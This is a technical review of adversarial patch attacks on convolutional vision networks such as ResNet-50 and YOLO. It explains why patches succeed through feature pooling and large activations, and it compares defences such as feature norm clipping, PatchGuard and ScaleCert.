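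Replacing the mean with a maximum would make the network more vulnerable, because a patch would then need only one position with a contribution just above 1. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, with each kind of pooling and found similar errors on clean photographs, 35.0% with the mean and 35.6% with the maximum. They argued that averaging encourages a network to respond to the full extent of an object, since every weak position lowers the score. If so, averaging also means that a patch must outweigh contributions from more positions on the real object.

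Average pooling is not a precondition for patch attacks, however, since the printed toaster patch also fooled VGG16, which doesn't use it.

### How far a patch's influence reaches

How strong a patch's response must be depends on how many positions it can affect. According to *PatchGuard*, each position in ResNet-50's final feature map has a receptive field of 483 × 483 pixels, but its effective receptive field is much smaller. Luo, Li and colleagues explained why in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017).

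A pixel's influence on a position can be measured by the derivative of the position's activation with respect to that pixel. In a stack of convolutions without ReLUs, this derivative is found by multiplying the weights along each path from the pixel to the position, then adding up the products. Pixels near the middle of the window have far more paths than pixels near the edge. For example, with a single row of pixels and ten layers of filters, each two pixels wide with both weights equal to one, the final position depends on 11 pixels. The middle pixel reaches it along 252 paths, and the pixel at either end along one.

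As layers are added, the path counts approach a Gaussian, or bell, curve. For $n$ layers of filters that are $k$ pixels wide and have equal weights, its standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

The full window grows in proportion to $n$, but $\sigma$ grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. Going from 10 to 40 layers of three-pixel filters widens the window from 21 to 81 pixels but only doubles $\sigma$, from 2.6 to 5.2. *Capacity allocation through neural network layers* (2019) reached the same bell shape and square-root growth by a separate derivation.

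The proof makes the simplifying assumption that all layers share the same weights or, if the weights are random, the same variance. With random weights, positive and negative derivatives cancel to an average of zero, and the variance of the derivative follows the bell curve. Including ReLUs requires further assumptions about independence. In simulations by Luo and colleagues, the effective field grew with the number of layers to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5.

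Training also widens the effective field. In a residual network that Luo and colleagues trained to label street scenes, the full window was 505 pixels wide, and training increased the effective field's diameter from about 100 pixels to about 150. A trained network therefore still responds mainly to the middle of each window, but a patch reaches further than a theory based on random weights predicts.

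### Why a successful patch needs a large feature vector

*Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) combined this theory with the pooling arithmetic. It argued that a universal patch affects too few positions to outweigh the rest of the image unless it produces a large feature vector at its location, and it proposed a defence that limits the size of such vectors.

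Let $d_{ij}$ be the change that the patch makes to the feature vector $f_{ij}$ of the clean image. The first step is exact. Imagine fading the patch in gradually, along a straight line from the photograph $x$ to the patched image $\tilde{x}$. The total change in feature $k$ is the average gradient along that line, $\bar{g}_{ij,k}$, multiplied by the change in the pixels:

$$d_{ij,k} = \bar{g}_{ij,k} \cdot (\tilde{x} - x)$$

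Pixels outside the patch don't change, so only the gradients at the patch's own pixels matter. Yu and colleagues replace the average gradient with the effective receptive field centred on $(i,j)$. This makes $\lVert d_{ij} \rVert$ fall off with distance from the patch, roughly like a bell curve.

The next step is the condition for success. Let $w_y$ and $w_t$ be the weight vectors of the true and target classes. Yu and colleagues ignore the constants $b_c$ and assume that the clean image contributes almost nothing to the target. The target then wins if

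$$\sum_{i,j} (w_t - w_y)\cdot d_{ij} \; > \; \sum_{i,j} w_y \cdot f_{ij}$$

The left side is what the patch adds to the target's lead, and the right side is the clean image's support for the true class.

To turn this into a statement about lengths, they assume that the two weight vectors are perpendicular and that $w_t$ is no longer than $w_y$. For weight vectors of equal length $\lVert w \rVert$, the left-hand term at each position is at most $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert w \rVert\,\lVert d_{ij} \rVert$, which it reaches when the change points along $w_t - w_y$. The right-hand term is at most $\lVert w \rVert\,\lVert f_{ij} \rVert$. If both terms reach these limits, the condition becomes

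$$\sqrt{2}\sum_{i,j} \lVert d_{ij} \rVert > \sum_{i,j} \lVert f_{ij} \rVert$$

The incremental feature norm ratio $R$ is the largest change divided by the mean norm of the clean image's feature vectors. Let $N$ be the sum of all the changes divided by the largest one. It is the number of positions that would produce the same total if each changed by the maximum. The bound is then

$$R = \frac{\max \lVert d_{ij} \rVert}{\operatorname{mean} \lVert f_{ij} \rVert} > \frac{49}{\sqrt{2}\,N}$$

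If only one position changed, $R$ would have to exceed about 35. If all 49 changed equally, 0.71 would be enough. For a patch on 5% of the image and a measured effective receptive field with a radius of 71 pixels, Yu and colleagues calculated a bound of 2.2. This implies that

$$N = \frac{49}{\sqrt{2}\times 2.2} \approx 16$$

The patch covers an area equal to about 2.5 positions, and its influence extends over the equivalent of about six times that area. The influence can fairly be called local because much of the map changes little, but it extends well beyond the patch's edges.

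### How firm the bound is

The bound is an estimate, because its two cosine assumptions err in different directions. Let $\alpha$ be the difference between the change's cosine with $w_t$ and its cosine with $w_y$, and let $\beta$ be the cosine between the clean features and $w_y$. If both are the same at every position, the condition is

$$R > \frac{49}{N}\cdot\frac{\beta}{\alpha}$$

Yu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to its maximum, $\sqrt{2}$, and $\beta$ to its maximum, 1. The value for $\alpha$ is safe, since a less efficient patch would need an even larger vector. The value for $\beta$ is probably too high, because features after a ReLU are never negative but class weights can be, so clean features generally aren't perfectly aligned with them. If $\beta$ were 0.5 and $\alpha$ stayed at its maximum, a ratio of 1.1 would be enough. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ generally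 don't reach their maximums, but defend the estimate because it agrees with their measurements. The two errors may partly cancel, because only the ratio $\beta/\alpha$ matters.

The assumption of perpendicular weights is reasonable for unrelated classes, such as a toaster and a banana, but less so for two breeds of dog. If the cosine between the weight vectors were 0.5, features that support the target would also support the true class, making the attack harder. The maximum of $\alpha$ would drop from $\sqrt{2}$ to 1, and the bound would rise from 2.2 to 3.1.

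The loosest step is the use of the effective receptive field, which is an average over many inputs. The line from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$ passes through images that contain a pattern the attacker optimised to produce an unusually strong response, so an average gradient cannot predict the size of the change. However, the bound depends only on the shape of the change across the map. Yu and colleagues checked this shape directly on ResNet-50 and found that the average change declined with distance from the patch, roughly following a bell curve.

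### What the patch does to ResNet-50

Yu and colleagues tested the bound with the LaVAN attack, which optimises the target class's logit minus the logit of the class it is meant to replace. They placed a patch covering 5% of the image at random locations on ImageNet photographs. Without a defence, the attack cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 0.3%. The ratio exceeded 2.2 in 99.2% of the images.

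Yu and colleagues also tested more directly whether patches cause abnormally large responses, by recording the largest feature norm anywhere in the final map for every image. The values for clean and patched images were clearly separated. This supports the first premise of Xu and colleagues, at least for the last layer of this network, with far more images than their single chart. The patched images were compared with clean photographs, though, so the result doesn't show how much an ordinary picture of a toaster would raise the norm.

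The ratio measures how much a vector changes, not its resulting length. Replacing a banana with a cup also changes the features underneath, even if both produce ordinary activations. The final column of the table therefore estimates the smallest norm that the vector at the patched position could have. Because activations after a ReLU are never negative, this norm is at least $\sqrt{R^2-1}$ times the mean norm if the clean vector had average length.

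| Stage of ResNet-50 | Average ratio | Smallest possible norm, relative to the clean mean |
|---|---|---|
| Second (early) | 1.05 | 0.3 |
| Third | 1.80 | 1.5 |
| Fourth | 2.98 | 2.8 |
| Fifth (final feature map) | 3.39 | 3.2 |

The feature maps in the earlier stages are too uneven for a single maximum to be informative, so Yu and colleagues used the mean change at the centre of the patch. Using the maximum would make those ratios higher.

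The early ratio of 1.05 does not indicate an abnormal response. Two perpendicular vectors of ordinary length differ by 1.41 times that length, so unrelated, ordinary content could cause a larger change. By the final map, the norm at the patch must be roughly three times the average. This growth bears on the claim that patches are so strong because their colours and shapes can be chosen freely. Extreme colours and contrast would directly raise the sums in the first layers, but the ratio is lowest there. The strength seems to build up as later layers combine the parts of the pattern.

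### Why the ratio is 3.4 and not 31

The ratio of 3.39 doesn't contradict the roughly 31-fold difference between the activations of 3.5 and 110 in Xu and colleagues' test, because the two figures measure different things.

The 31-fold difference concerns individual neurons, whereas the ratio compares whole vectors of 2,048 features, so single neurons can change much more than a moderate ratio suggests. If all 2,048 activations were equal and one of them rose 31-fold, the change would be 30 times the original activation. The original vector's length would be $\sqrt{2048} \approx 45$ times that activation, so the ratio would be only 0.66. If a patch changed only a tenth of the features, all equally, a ratio of 3.39 would require each of them to change by about 11 times the typical activation.

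The inputs and baselines differ as well. Activation maximisation changed the whole image to maximise one neuron's activation, and its baseline was a regularised synthetic image. The patch controlled 5% of the pixels and had to raise a class score on many photographs, and its baseline was real photographs. The ratio is therefore the better guide to what a patch does in a network. It indicates a response a few times stronger than normal across about a third of the map, which is enough to dominate the average.

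### Outvoting and altering the object's features

The claim that a patch "suppresses" the real object, or that its activations "override" the object, can mean two things. The patch may leave the object's features unchanged but outweigh them in the average, or it may alter them so that the features at the object's positions no longer support the true class.

Softmax probabilities don't show whether a patch has added evidence for the target class or removed evidence for the true class. Suppose a network has only two classes and gives a photo of a banana a logit of 10 for "banana" and 0 for the target, so the probability of "banana" is almost 100%. A patch that raises the target's logit to 14.6 and leaves the "banana" logit at 10 reduces that probability to 1%. So does a patch that cuts the "banana" logit to 0 and raises the target's to 4.6, but only this second patch removes evidence for the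 banana.

An attack can raise the target class's logit or lower the true class's, and the usual objective doesn't favour either. With two classes, a small rise in the first increases the target's log-probability as much as an equal fall in the second. The LaVAN objective also weights the two equally, so the optimiser will use whichever is easier.

Raw logits are more informative than probabilities, and local contributions are more informative still. The sum of $w_y \cdot d_{ij}$ over the positions away from the patch measures the change in support for the true class there. This sum would be near zero if the patch only added stronger evidence for another class, and strongly negative if it altered the object's features.

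*PatchGuard* counted ResNet-50's wrong local predictions before and after an attack with a patch covering 3% of the pixels. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and CIFAR-10 is a ten-class set of small images.

| Images | Wrong local predictions, clean | Wrong local predictions, attacked | Attacked images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.9% | 84.4% | 99.9% |
| ImageNette | 15.3% | 56.4% | 99.1% |
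| CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 67.0% | 95.5% |

On ImageNette, 43.6% of the local predictions were still correct under attack, but the network classified only 0.9% of the images correctly. Many positions favoured the true class but were outvoted. *PatchGuard* also reports that the attack tended to produce extremely large local logits for the wrong class, as expected from the arithmetic.

The same data contain evidence of alteration. The share of wrong local predictions on ImageNette rose by 41 percentage points, or about 20 of 49 positions, but a patch of this size covers the area of only 1.5 positions. The patch must have changed the predictions at many positions it didn't cover, so both processes occurred at once.

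Karmon and colleagues found evidence that seems to count against the idea that the patch outweighs the rest of the image. They took patched images and adjusted all the pixels by gradient ascent until the network predicted the original class again. They reasoned that if the patch was by far the most salient thing in the image, most of the adjustments should fall on it. Many fell on the original object instead, and in some images the patch received hardly any. They contrasted this result with Brown and colleagues' salience explanation.

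However, the test shows where small changes are most effective, which may not be where the current score comes from. Every position has the same weight in an average, so adding one unit of support for the true class at the object does as much to reverse the result as removing one unit of support for the target class at the patch. A patch could supply nearly all of the target's score even if the result is harder to reverse there than at the object. The adjustments to the object may even indicate that its features were still intact and responsive.

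Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022) tested alteration more directly in *Carpet-bombing patch*. They ignored the class scores and optimised a patch to change the features outside its own area as much as possible. A 50 × 50 pixel patch in the top-left corner reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet photographs from 76.06% to 0.69%, almost as far as a patch optimised for misclassification, which reduced it to 0.17%.

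This shows that an attacker can do great damage without aiming at any class. The changes outside the patch may not have been sufficient on their own, though, because the optimisation also left the features under the patch free to grow, and those enter the average too. The average change across the map was concentrated near the patch, as the theory of effective receptive fields predicts, and the patch mainly affected about 13% of the features. On ResNet-18, a related network that Labarbarie and colleagues hadn't used to make the patch, the effect on the surrounding area almost vanished and accuracy fell only from 70.14% to 62.99%. That effect therefore depends on the particular weights of one network.

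### Detectors without a single label

It should be harder for a patch to outweigh the rest of the image in an object detector, because detectors don't average the image into one label. YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, divides the image into a grid. For each cell, it predicts several boxes, an objectness score for how likely each box is to contain an object, and class probabilities. A strong "toaster" response in one corner isn't averaged with the response to a pedestrian in another, so Brown and colleagues expected a toaster patch not to affect detections elsewhere in the image.

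DPatch, an early attack that trains a patch to be detected as an object itself, roughly supports this. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) found that when they limited the patch's colours to the range of a real image, YOLOv3 often detected the patch with high confidence but still found the other objects. Mean average precision (mAP), which is the mean of each class's average precision, fell from 55.4 to 39.6.

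Lee and Kolter then optimised another patch to make the detector as wrong as possible about the objects already present. With the same colour limits, mAP fell to 13.8. When they printed the patch on ordinary paper and held it in front of a webcam, the detector stopped detecting objects that the patch didn't touch. Brown and colleagues' prediction therefore seems reasonable for patches that imitate an object, but it fails for patches optimised to hide other objects.

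The fall to 13.8 overstates the patch's effect on objects it doesn't cover. Lee and Kolter placed the patch at random, so it sometimes covered objects. False boxes on the patch also lower mAP, even if the detector finds every real object. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019) removed both problems by keeping the patch in the top-left corner, using only images in which it overlapped no object of the attacked class, and discarding false detections at the patch.

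A patch covering less than 6% of the image reduced YOLOv2's mAP from 76.04 to 55.42 when it was optimised separately for each image. With a white square, random noise or a cut-out of an ordinary object in its place, mAP stayed between 75.9 and 76.4, so neither occlusion nor mere unfamiliarity can explain the drop. A universal patch for each class worked about as well on unseen images, reducing mAP from 76.85 to 56.24. The effect varied widely between classes. The score for aeroplanes fell from 79 to 30, while the score for dining tables hardly changed.

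These attacks lowered the class probabilities at the objects' locations, so outvoting could still have occurred within each grid cell, with another class gaining the probability. Saha and colleagues also attacked objectness, and mAP fell from 76.04 to 58.49. Each box has its own objectness score, which doesn't have to add up to one with other scores, so a strong response at the patch cannot reduce it through softmax. The patch must have changed the features that the detector used at the object's location.

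Saha and colleagues altered YOLOv2 so that the filters in its later layers were only one position wide and could no longer combine neighbouring positions. The universal attack then had no effect, with an mAP of 59.55 before and 59.57 after. The patch's influence must therefore travel through the wider filters in the original's later layers, which carry information from one part of the image to another. The altered detector scored about 17 points lower on clean images. The wider filters also let a detector use context, such as the sky around an aeroplane.

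A gentler method kept most of that benefit. During training, Saha and colleagues penalised the detector when features outside an object's box influenced its detection. The clean score was 76.09, almost the same as the original. The universal attack reduced it to 64.84 instead of 56.24, so the detector depended less on distant regions but was still influenced by them.

A patch can also make a segmentation network mislabel pixels that the patch doesn't cover. Labarbarie and colleagues put a large patch, about 9% of the image, in the middle of street scenes. The share of pixels outside the patch that were labeled correctly, averaged over the classes, fell from 78% to about 55%.

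Their results across tasks give a rough idea of how much pooling matters. They tested the same kind of feature-changing patch on a classifier and a detector, covering between 5% and 6% of the image each time. ResNet-50 lost almost all of its accuracy, while YOLOv2 kept about four fifths of its mAP, which fell from 72.77 to 59.04 when detections overlapping the patch were excluded. The networks, images and measures differ, so the comparison cannot isolate pooling as the cause. But it fits the view that altering distant features does limited damage by itself, and that a patch becomes overwhelming when its own response also enters a shared average.

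Distance weakens the effect in physical tests too. Lee and Kolter had to enlarge their printed patch to remove detections far from it, and the patch failed against objects that the detector recognised with enough confidence. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reports that its patches created false detections and suppressed neighbouring objects in digital images, but it reports no frame of drone footage in which the printed patches worked as intended.

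## What happens when large activations are masked or limited

Yu and colleagues found long feature vectors where a patch had fooled ResNet-50, but this measurement alone can't show that the long vectors caused the error. Defences that limit or remove strong responses can test this. If large activations cause the error, limiting them should restore the correct label, and a patch forced to keep its activations small should fail. Testing the second prediction requires a defence-aware attack, because only an attacker who knows about the limit will search for patches that work within it.

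### Shortening long feature vectors

Yu and colleagues built a limit into existing networks. Their feature norm clipping layer computes the mean norm of all the feature vectors in a map and shortens any vector that exceeds a multiple $\kappa$ of that mean:

$$f'_{ij} = \frac{f_{ij}}{\lVert f_{ij} \rVert}\,\min\big(\lVert f_{ij} \rVert,\; \kappa \operatorname{mean}\lVert f \rVert\big)$$

The layer keeps the direction of each vector, so the mix of features at that position stays the same. Yu and colleagues inserted one of these layers, which have no weights to train, after each block of the network. They kept the trained weights and updated only the stored averages used to normalise activations. Any gain in accuracy therefore comes from the limit rather than retraining.

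In the 7 × 7 example, a patch that controls 4 positions needs a contribution of 11.25 at each to match the object's total of 45. If every vector contributes its full norm to one class, the map has 45 vectors of norm 1 and 4 of norm 11.25, so the mean norm is 90/49, or 1.84. With $\kappa = 1$, clipping shortens the four long vectors to 1.84, and the patch then contributes about 7.3 in total, compared with the object's 45.

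The attacker can respond by making the four vectors even longer, because they raise the mean and with it the limit. If the patch produces a norm of $v$ at $m$ positions, the mean is $(49 - m + mv)/49$, and after clipping the patch contributes $m$ times that. This exceeds the object's $49 - m$ only if

$$v > \left(\frac{49-m}{m}\right)^2$$

which is the square of the threshold without clipping.

| Positions the patch controls | Norm needed without clipping | Norm needed with one clipping layer |
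|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2,304 |
| 4 | 11.25 | 127 |
| 16 | 2.06 | 4.25 |
| 25 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

A single clipping layer thus severely hinders a patch that relies on an extreme response at a few positions, but not one that produces a moderate response across half the map. If the response covers the equivalent of 16 positions, roughly what Yu and colleagues' calculation implies for ResNet-50, the layer only doubles the threshold. Clipping after every block should hinder patches more, because their response builds up from layer to layer. Yu and colleagues did find that accuracy under attack fell when they used too few clipping layers.

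They optimised their patches on the clipped networks themselves, so the attacks were defence-aware. The patches covered 5% of the image and aimed at "toaster". These are the results on ImageNet for Brown and colleagues' attack, with $\kappa = 1.1$:

| Network | Clean, undefended | Attacked, undefended | Clean, clipped | Attacked, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.3% | 73.3% | 59.6% |
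| Inception-V3 | 77.9% | 0.4% | 74.3% | 59.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.6% | 4.7% | 65.5% | 49.5% |

The LaVAN attack gave almost the same figures. This is good evidence that large activations cause most of the errors, because the attacker was free to find a patch that works with short vectors, but the optimisation mostly failed to produce one.

Accuracy under attack didn't depend much on the target class. With $\kappa = 1$, it ranged from 55.7% for "paper towel" to 63.3% for "water jug". The shape of the patch mattered slightly, as the arithmetic predicts. A patch four times as wide as it was high spanned more than 44% of the image's width, so it influenced more positions, and accuracy fell from 58.3% to 55.4%.

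Accuracy fell more, to 50.6%, when Yu and colleagues optimised a patch for any location in a single photograph instead of using a universal patch. Their derivation assumes a universal patch, and they say that why clipping still works in this case needs further investigation.

The group developed the method further in a journal paper, *Improving Adversarial Robustness Against Universal Patch Attacks Through Feature Norm Suppressing* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The code repository, *FNS* by jschenthu, has three variants. One uses the same limits as the 2021 method, 1.1 times the mean on ImageNet and 1.2 on CIFAR-10. The other two have an extra parameter and, judging by the script names, apparently use exponential and Gaussian functions. They probably shrink a vector more the further it exceeds the limit, which would stop an attacker from gaining anything by raising the mean. The repository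 also applies the method to an object detector, with looser limits of 1.35 to 1.4.

### The errors that remain

The clipped ResNet-50's accuracy is still 13.7 percentage points lower under attack than on clean photographs. Some of this loss is unrelated to activations, because any square that covers 5% of a photograph will sometimes hide the part that identifies the object. Testing the network with blank squares of the same size in the same places would measure this part of the loss.

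The nearest available figure comes from *ScaleCert* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a study of defences based on the first layers of a network. The researchers took 10,000 ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly and added a patch covering 5% of each, which reduced accuracy to 14.0%. Automatically locating and covering the suspected patches raised accuracy to 85.8%.

If occlusion also made the clipped network lose 14.2% of its correct answers, its accuracy would fall from 73.3% to 62.9%, only 3.3 points above the 59.6% that Yu and colleagues measured. But 14.2% probably overstates the effect of occlusion, because it includes photographs in which the search covered the wrong place. If the network lost 5% of its correct answers to occlusion, accuracy would be 69.6%, and 10 points of the gap would need another explanation. Other networks can lose a region with almost no drop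 in accuracy. *PatchGuard* reports that removing a window of 8 × 8 positions from a 26 × 26 map lowered average accuracy on the ten ImageNette classes from 95.9% to 95.7%.

Clipping also makes the search for a patch harder, which could hide some weaknesses. Once a vector exceeds the limit, lengthening it has almost no effect on the output, so the gradient shrinks and mostly carries information about the vector's direction. Yu and colleagues derive this result and present it as a reason the defence works. An attacker can compensate for a small gradient with larger steps, but a stronger optimiser might still find patches that theirs missed. They measured the 59.6% accuracy only under the attacks they tried, so the worst case could be lower.

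### Bounding the influence of each region

*PatchGuard* and an earlier defence, Clipped BagNet, bound how much any patch can contribute to the result. This provides a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on the strength of any particular attack. An image is certified if a proof shows that no patch up to a given size, whatever its content or location, can make the defended network give a wrong answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that are certified.

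The proofs need a network in which a patch can reach only a few positions. BagNet is a variant of ResNet-50 that replaces many of the 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters to keep the receptive fields small. In the version that *PatchGuard* mainly uses, each position of the final map depends on only 17 × 17 pixels. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide, the receptive field $r$ pixels wide, and neighbouring receptive fields $s$ pixels apart, the patch can affect at most

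$$w = \left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

positions in each direction. With $p = 32$, about 2% of a photograph, and $s = 8$, $w$ is 6. The patch can then change at most 36 of the 676 positions, or about 5%.

Those 36 positions could still decide the class if their local logits, the scores that each position gives to each class, were large enough. Clipped BagNet prevents this by passing every local logit $u$ through

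$$\tanh(0.05\,u - 1)$$

which always lies between −1 and 1. A logit of 20 becomes 0 and a logit of 60 becomes 0.96, so raising it from 60 to 600 adds less than 0.04. At each position it controls, a patch can favour a wrong class over the true one by at most 2. If the patch controls $k$ positions and the rest of the image favours the true class by more than $2k$, no patch can change the result.

*PatchGuard* removes the strongest evidence instead of compressing it. It first sets negative local logits to zero. Then, for each class, it finds the $w \times w$ window with the most evidence for that class, deletes the window and adds up the remaining evidence. It predicts the class with the highest remaining total.

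The proof takes only a few steps. Suppose the patch produces evidence $e$ for "toaster", and the rest of the image contains toaster evidence $t$. The defence deletes the window with the most toaster evidence, $e'$. This is at least as much as $e$, because the patch's own window is one of the candidates. The remaining evidence is

$$t + e - e' \le t$$

So the patch can never raise the toaster score above the toaster evidence already in the rest of the photograph. The true class can lose evidence where the patch erases it and where the defence deletes that class's strongest remaining window. If the true class's score still exceeds the upper limit for every other class, for every possible patch location, the image is certified.

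| Patch size | Clipped BagNet, ImageNet | *PatchGuard*, ImageNet | Clipped BagNet, ImageNette | *PatchGuard*, ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.4% | 32.3% | 74.6% | 89.0% |
| 2% | 7.1% | 26.0% | 60.9% | 86.7% |
| 3% | 3.1% | 19.7% | 45.9% | 83.0% |

These figures are all certified accuracies from *PatchGuard*'s evaluation. The difference between the two defences isn't due to masking alone, because *PatchGuard* also trained its networks to improve the provable margin.

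The main drawback is the small receptive field. Without a defence, BagNet reaches 56.5% accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs, about 20 points below ResNet-50, and masking for a 2% patch lowers this only to 54.6%. Yu and colleagues tried the masking on an ordinary ResNet-50 with a window four positions wide. Accuracy under a defence-aware attack was 33.8%, compared with 0.3% with no defence and 59.6% with clipping. A patch in ResNet-50 influences positions beyond such a window, so the proof no longer applies.

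The guarantees show that limiting each region's influence is enough to stop a patch. Because the proofs cover every possible patch, including those that produce weak responses, they don't establish whether an attack on an ordinary network needs large activations. Clipping in ResNet-50 is better evidence on that question because it doesn't change the network's receptive fields or trained weights.

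### The strongest neurons in the first layer

Yu and colleagues found the smallest relative change early in the network, but Han and colleagues argue that a patch needs strong responses from the first layer. They reason that a network recognises an ordinary object by its deep features, while a patch must produce strong shallow features or its effect will fade in later layers.

Han and colleagues added up the activations at each position of ResNet-50's first layer, marked the 200 positions with the highest totals, and grouped nearby marked positions into clusters. They did this for 10,000 photographs with and without a "toaster" patch. About 75% of the patched images had a single cluster, whereas more than 75% of the clean images had over three. When they covered the region where the marked positions were concentrated, most patched images got their correct label back, and the labels of clean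 images seldom changed.

This can be reconciled with the ratio of about 1 that Yu and colleagues measured in an early layer. Han and colleagues' test locates the strongest responses, while the ratio measures how much the patch changes a feature vector compared with the average norm. The first layer of ResNet-50 has 112 × 112 positions, and a patch covering 5% of the image lies over about 625 of them. If the responses there were only slightly stronger than those to the strongest edges elsewhere, the patch could produce all 200 of the strongest responses without any extreme activation. High contrast over the whole patch would be enough, because strong edges in photographs are usually scattered.

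Han and colleagues also measured earlier in the network, at the output of the first convolution, while Yu and colleagues measured at the end of the next stage, several layers later. One comparison in *ScaleCert* does concern size. The highest position totals were much larger in a patched image than in a clean one, but the comparison covers only one pair of images.

#### Penalising the first layer's activations

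Han and colleagues then tested whether a patch can succeed without strong responses in the first layer. They optimised patches to minimise

$$-\log P(\text{target}) + \lambda \sum (w_0 * x_p)$$

where $x_p$ is the patched image, $w_0$ stands for the first layer's filters, and $*$ is convolution. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the attacker cares about low activations. The detector reported a patch if one small window contained more than 90% of the strongest positions.

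When Han and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.01, the patch lost nearly all of its effect. The attack's success rate fell to 7.9%, but its detection rate fell only to 82.1%. This agrees with the prediction that a patch fails when it has to keep its activations small.

However, the formula makes it unclear what the penalty did. It adds up the filters' raw sums, without a ReLU or an absolute value, so a large positive response at one edge can cancel a large negative one at another. The total is linear in the pixel values, so an optimiser can lower it by changing the patch's overall colour while leaving the contrast, and therefore many strong activations, in place. If the experiment used the formula in this form, the drop to 7.9% may partly reflect a restriction on colour. A penalty on the activations after the ReLU, or on the 200 strongest positions, would be a more direct test.

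The detection rate counts both patched images in which the detector found the right region and clean images in which it correctly reported nothing, so it can be higher than the share of patches found. If half of the images were clean and the detector handled them all correctly, a rate of 82.1% would mean that it found about 64% of the patches.

#### A guarantee of detection

*ScaleCert* also turns these observations into a certified defence. The network keeps only the strongest 10% to 20% of positions in the first layer and sets the rest to zero, after some additional training under this restriction. It then classifies the image repeatedly, each time with a different window covered. If all the results agree, it outputs that class. Otherwise it may raise an alarm.

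An image is certified if the network classifies it correctly with each window covered in turn. Suppose an attacker adds a patch to such an image and changes the predicted class. At least one window contains the whole patch. Covering that window produces the same input as covering it in the clean image, so the network gives the correct class. This differs from its prediction for the uncovered image, so the defence detects the attack.

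The proof relies on covering the patch, not on the patch having strong activations. Removing weak positions mainly reduces the number of windows the defence must check and stops some clean images from causing disagreement. For a patch covering 2% of the image, an earlier method that tries every window needs 36,481 classifications and about 49 seconds per image, while *ScaleCert* needs fewer than 100.

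On ImageNet, *ScaleCert*'s certified accuracy was 60.4% for patches covering 1% of the image, 55.4% for 2%, 52.8% for 3% and 42.7% for 8%. These figures are much higher than *PatchGuard*'s, but the guarantee is weaker because the network may raise an alarm instead of outputting the correct class. The best earlier detector of this type certified 36.3% for a 1% patch.

More recent work tries to prove the robustness of a network as it stands, without a special defence. Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, divide the pixels into $m$ groups and let the attacker change $k$ of them. In each chosen group, the change can have an $L_2$ norm of at most $\varepsilon$. Checking every choice of groups takes too long, so they replace it with one condition on the total change:

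$$\sum_{g=1}^{m} \lVert x^{(g)} - x^{*(g)} \rVert_2 \le k\varepsilon$$

Here $x^{*(g)}$ is the original content of group $g$ and $x^{(g)}$ is the altered content. The condition allows every attack in the original problem and some others, so a proof for all the attacks it allows also covers the original ones. On images of digits, the method verified 91% of the samples for one network trained to resist attacks, compared with at most 70% for earlier methods. These results aren't comparable with the ImageNet results because the images are much simpler and the size of the change within each group is limited, which isn't true of ordinary patch attacks.

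### Large activations as a warning sign

Other defences leave the network unchanged and detect attacks from unusual activations. Their results show how consistently large activations accompany patches, and in which layers, but those activations may not cause the network's errors.

Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis*, present Z-Mask, which locates a patch and blacks it out. For every activation $h$ it computes a z-score,

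$$z = \frac{h - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that feature on images without attacks. A score of 5 means that the activation lies five standard deviations above normal. Z-Mask averages the scores over neighbouring positions, first in large windows and then in smaller ones, so that isolated strong responses disappear and connected regions remain.

It combines such maps from shallow and deep layers because neither is sufficient alone. Rossolini and colleagues found that shallow layers showed a patch's outline precisely, but harmless parts of a scene also produced unusually strong responses there. Those responses didn't carry over to deeper layers, whereas the patch's responses grew, so deep layers separated patches from harmless content well, though they located them only roughly. This fits both earlier findings, that strong first-layer responses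 concentrate on the patch and that the ratio increases with depth. It also suggests that strong early activations aren't enough to make a pattern adversarial.

Rossolini and colleagues tested Z-Mask on segmentation networks and object detectors, using both digital patches and photographs of printed ones. They report that it outperformed earlier methods at finding and masking patches, and that it remained robust against defence-aware attacks. The mask is a smooth function of the activations, so an attacker can use gradients to search for a patch that evades it, but that patch must produce lower activations.

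They also made patches with a deliberate trade-off between low activations and damage. The objective was a weighted combination of the two,

$$(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{activation}} + \beta\,L_{\text{attack}}$$

with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. A low $\beta$ forces the patch to cause less abnormal activation. The researchers found that the patches' activations and their effect on the network were closely related. But a low $\beta$ also gives less weight to the attack itself, so a weaker effect would be expected even if activations played no part. Fixing a maximum activation and then optimising only for damage would avoid this problem, and attacking a network with clipping layers comes close to that.

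*Real-time Detection of Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2021) describes a simpler detector called HyperNeuron. For each feature in one layer, it computes either the mean or the standard deviation over all positions, which discards where in the image a response occurs. It then converts the result into a z-score, averages the highest scores and flags the image if that average exceeds a threshold. The check takes 0.86 milliseconds.

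For patches covering 16% of the image, the standard deviation in ResNet-50's last block worked best. This is consistent with a concentrated response, because a few positions with very high values increase the spread of a feature more reliably than its mean. For faint perturbations of the whole image, the mean in an earlier layer was the better measure.

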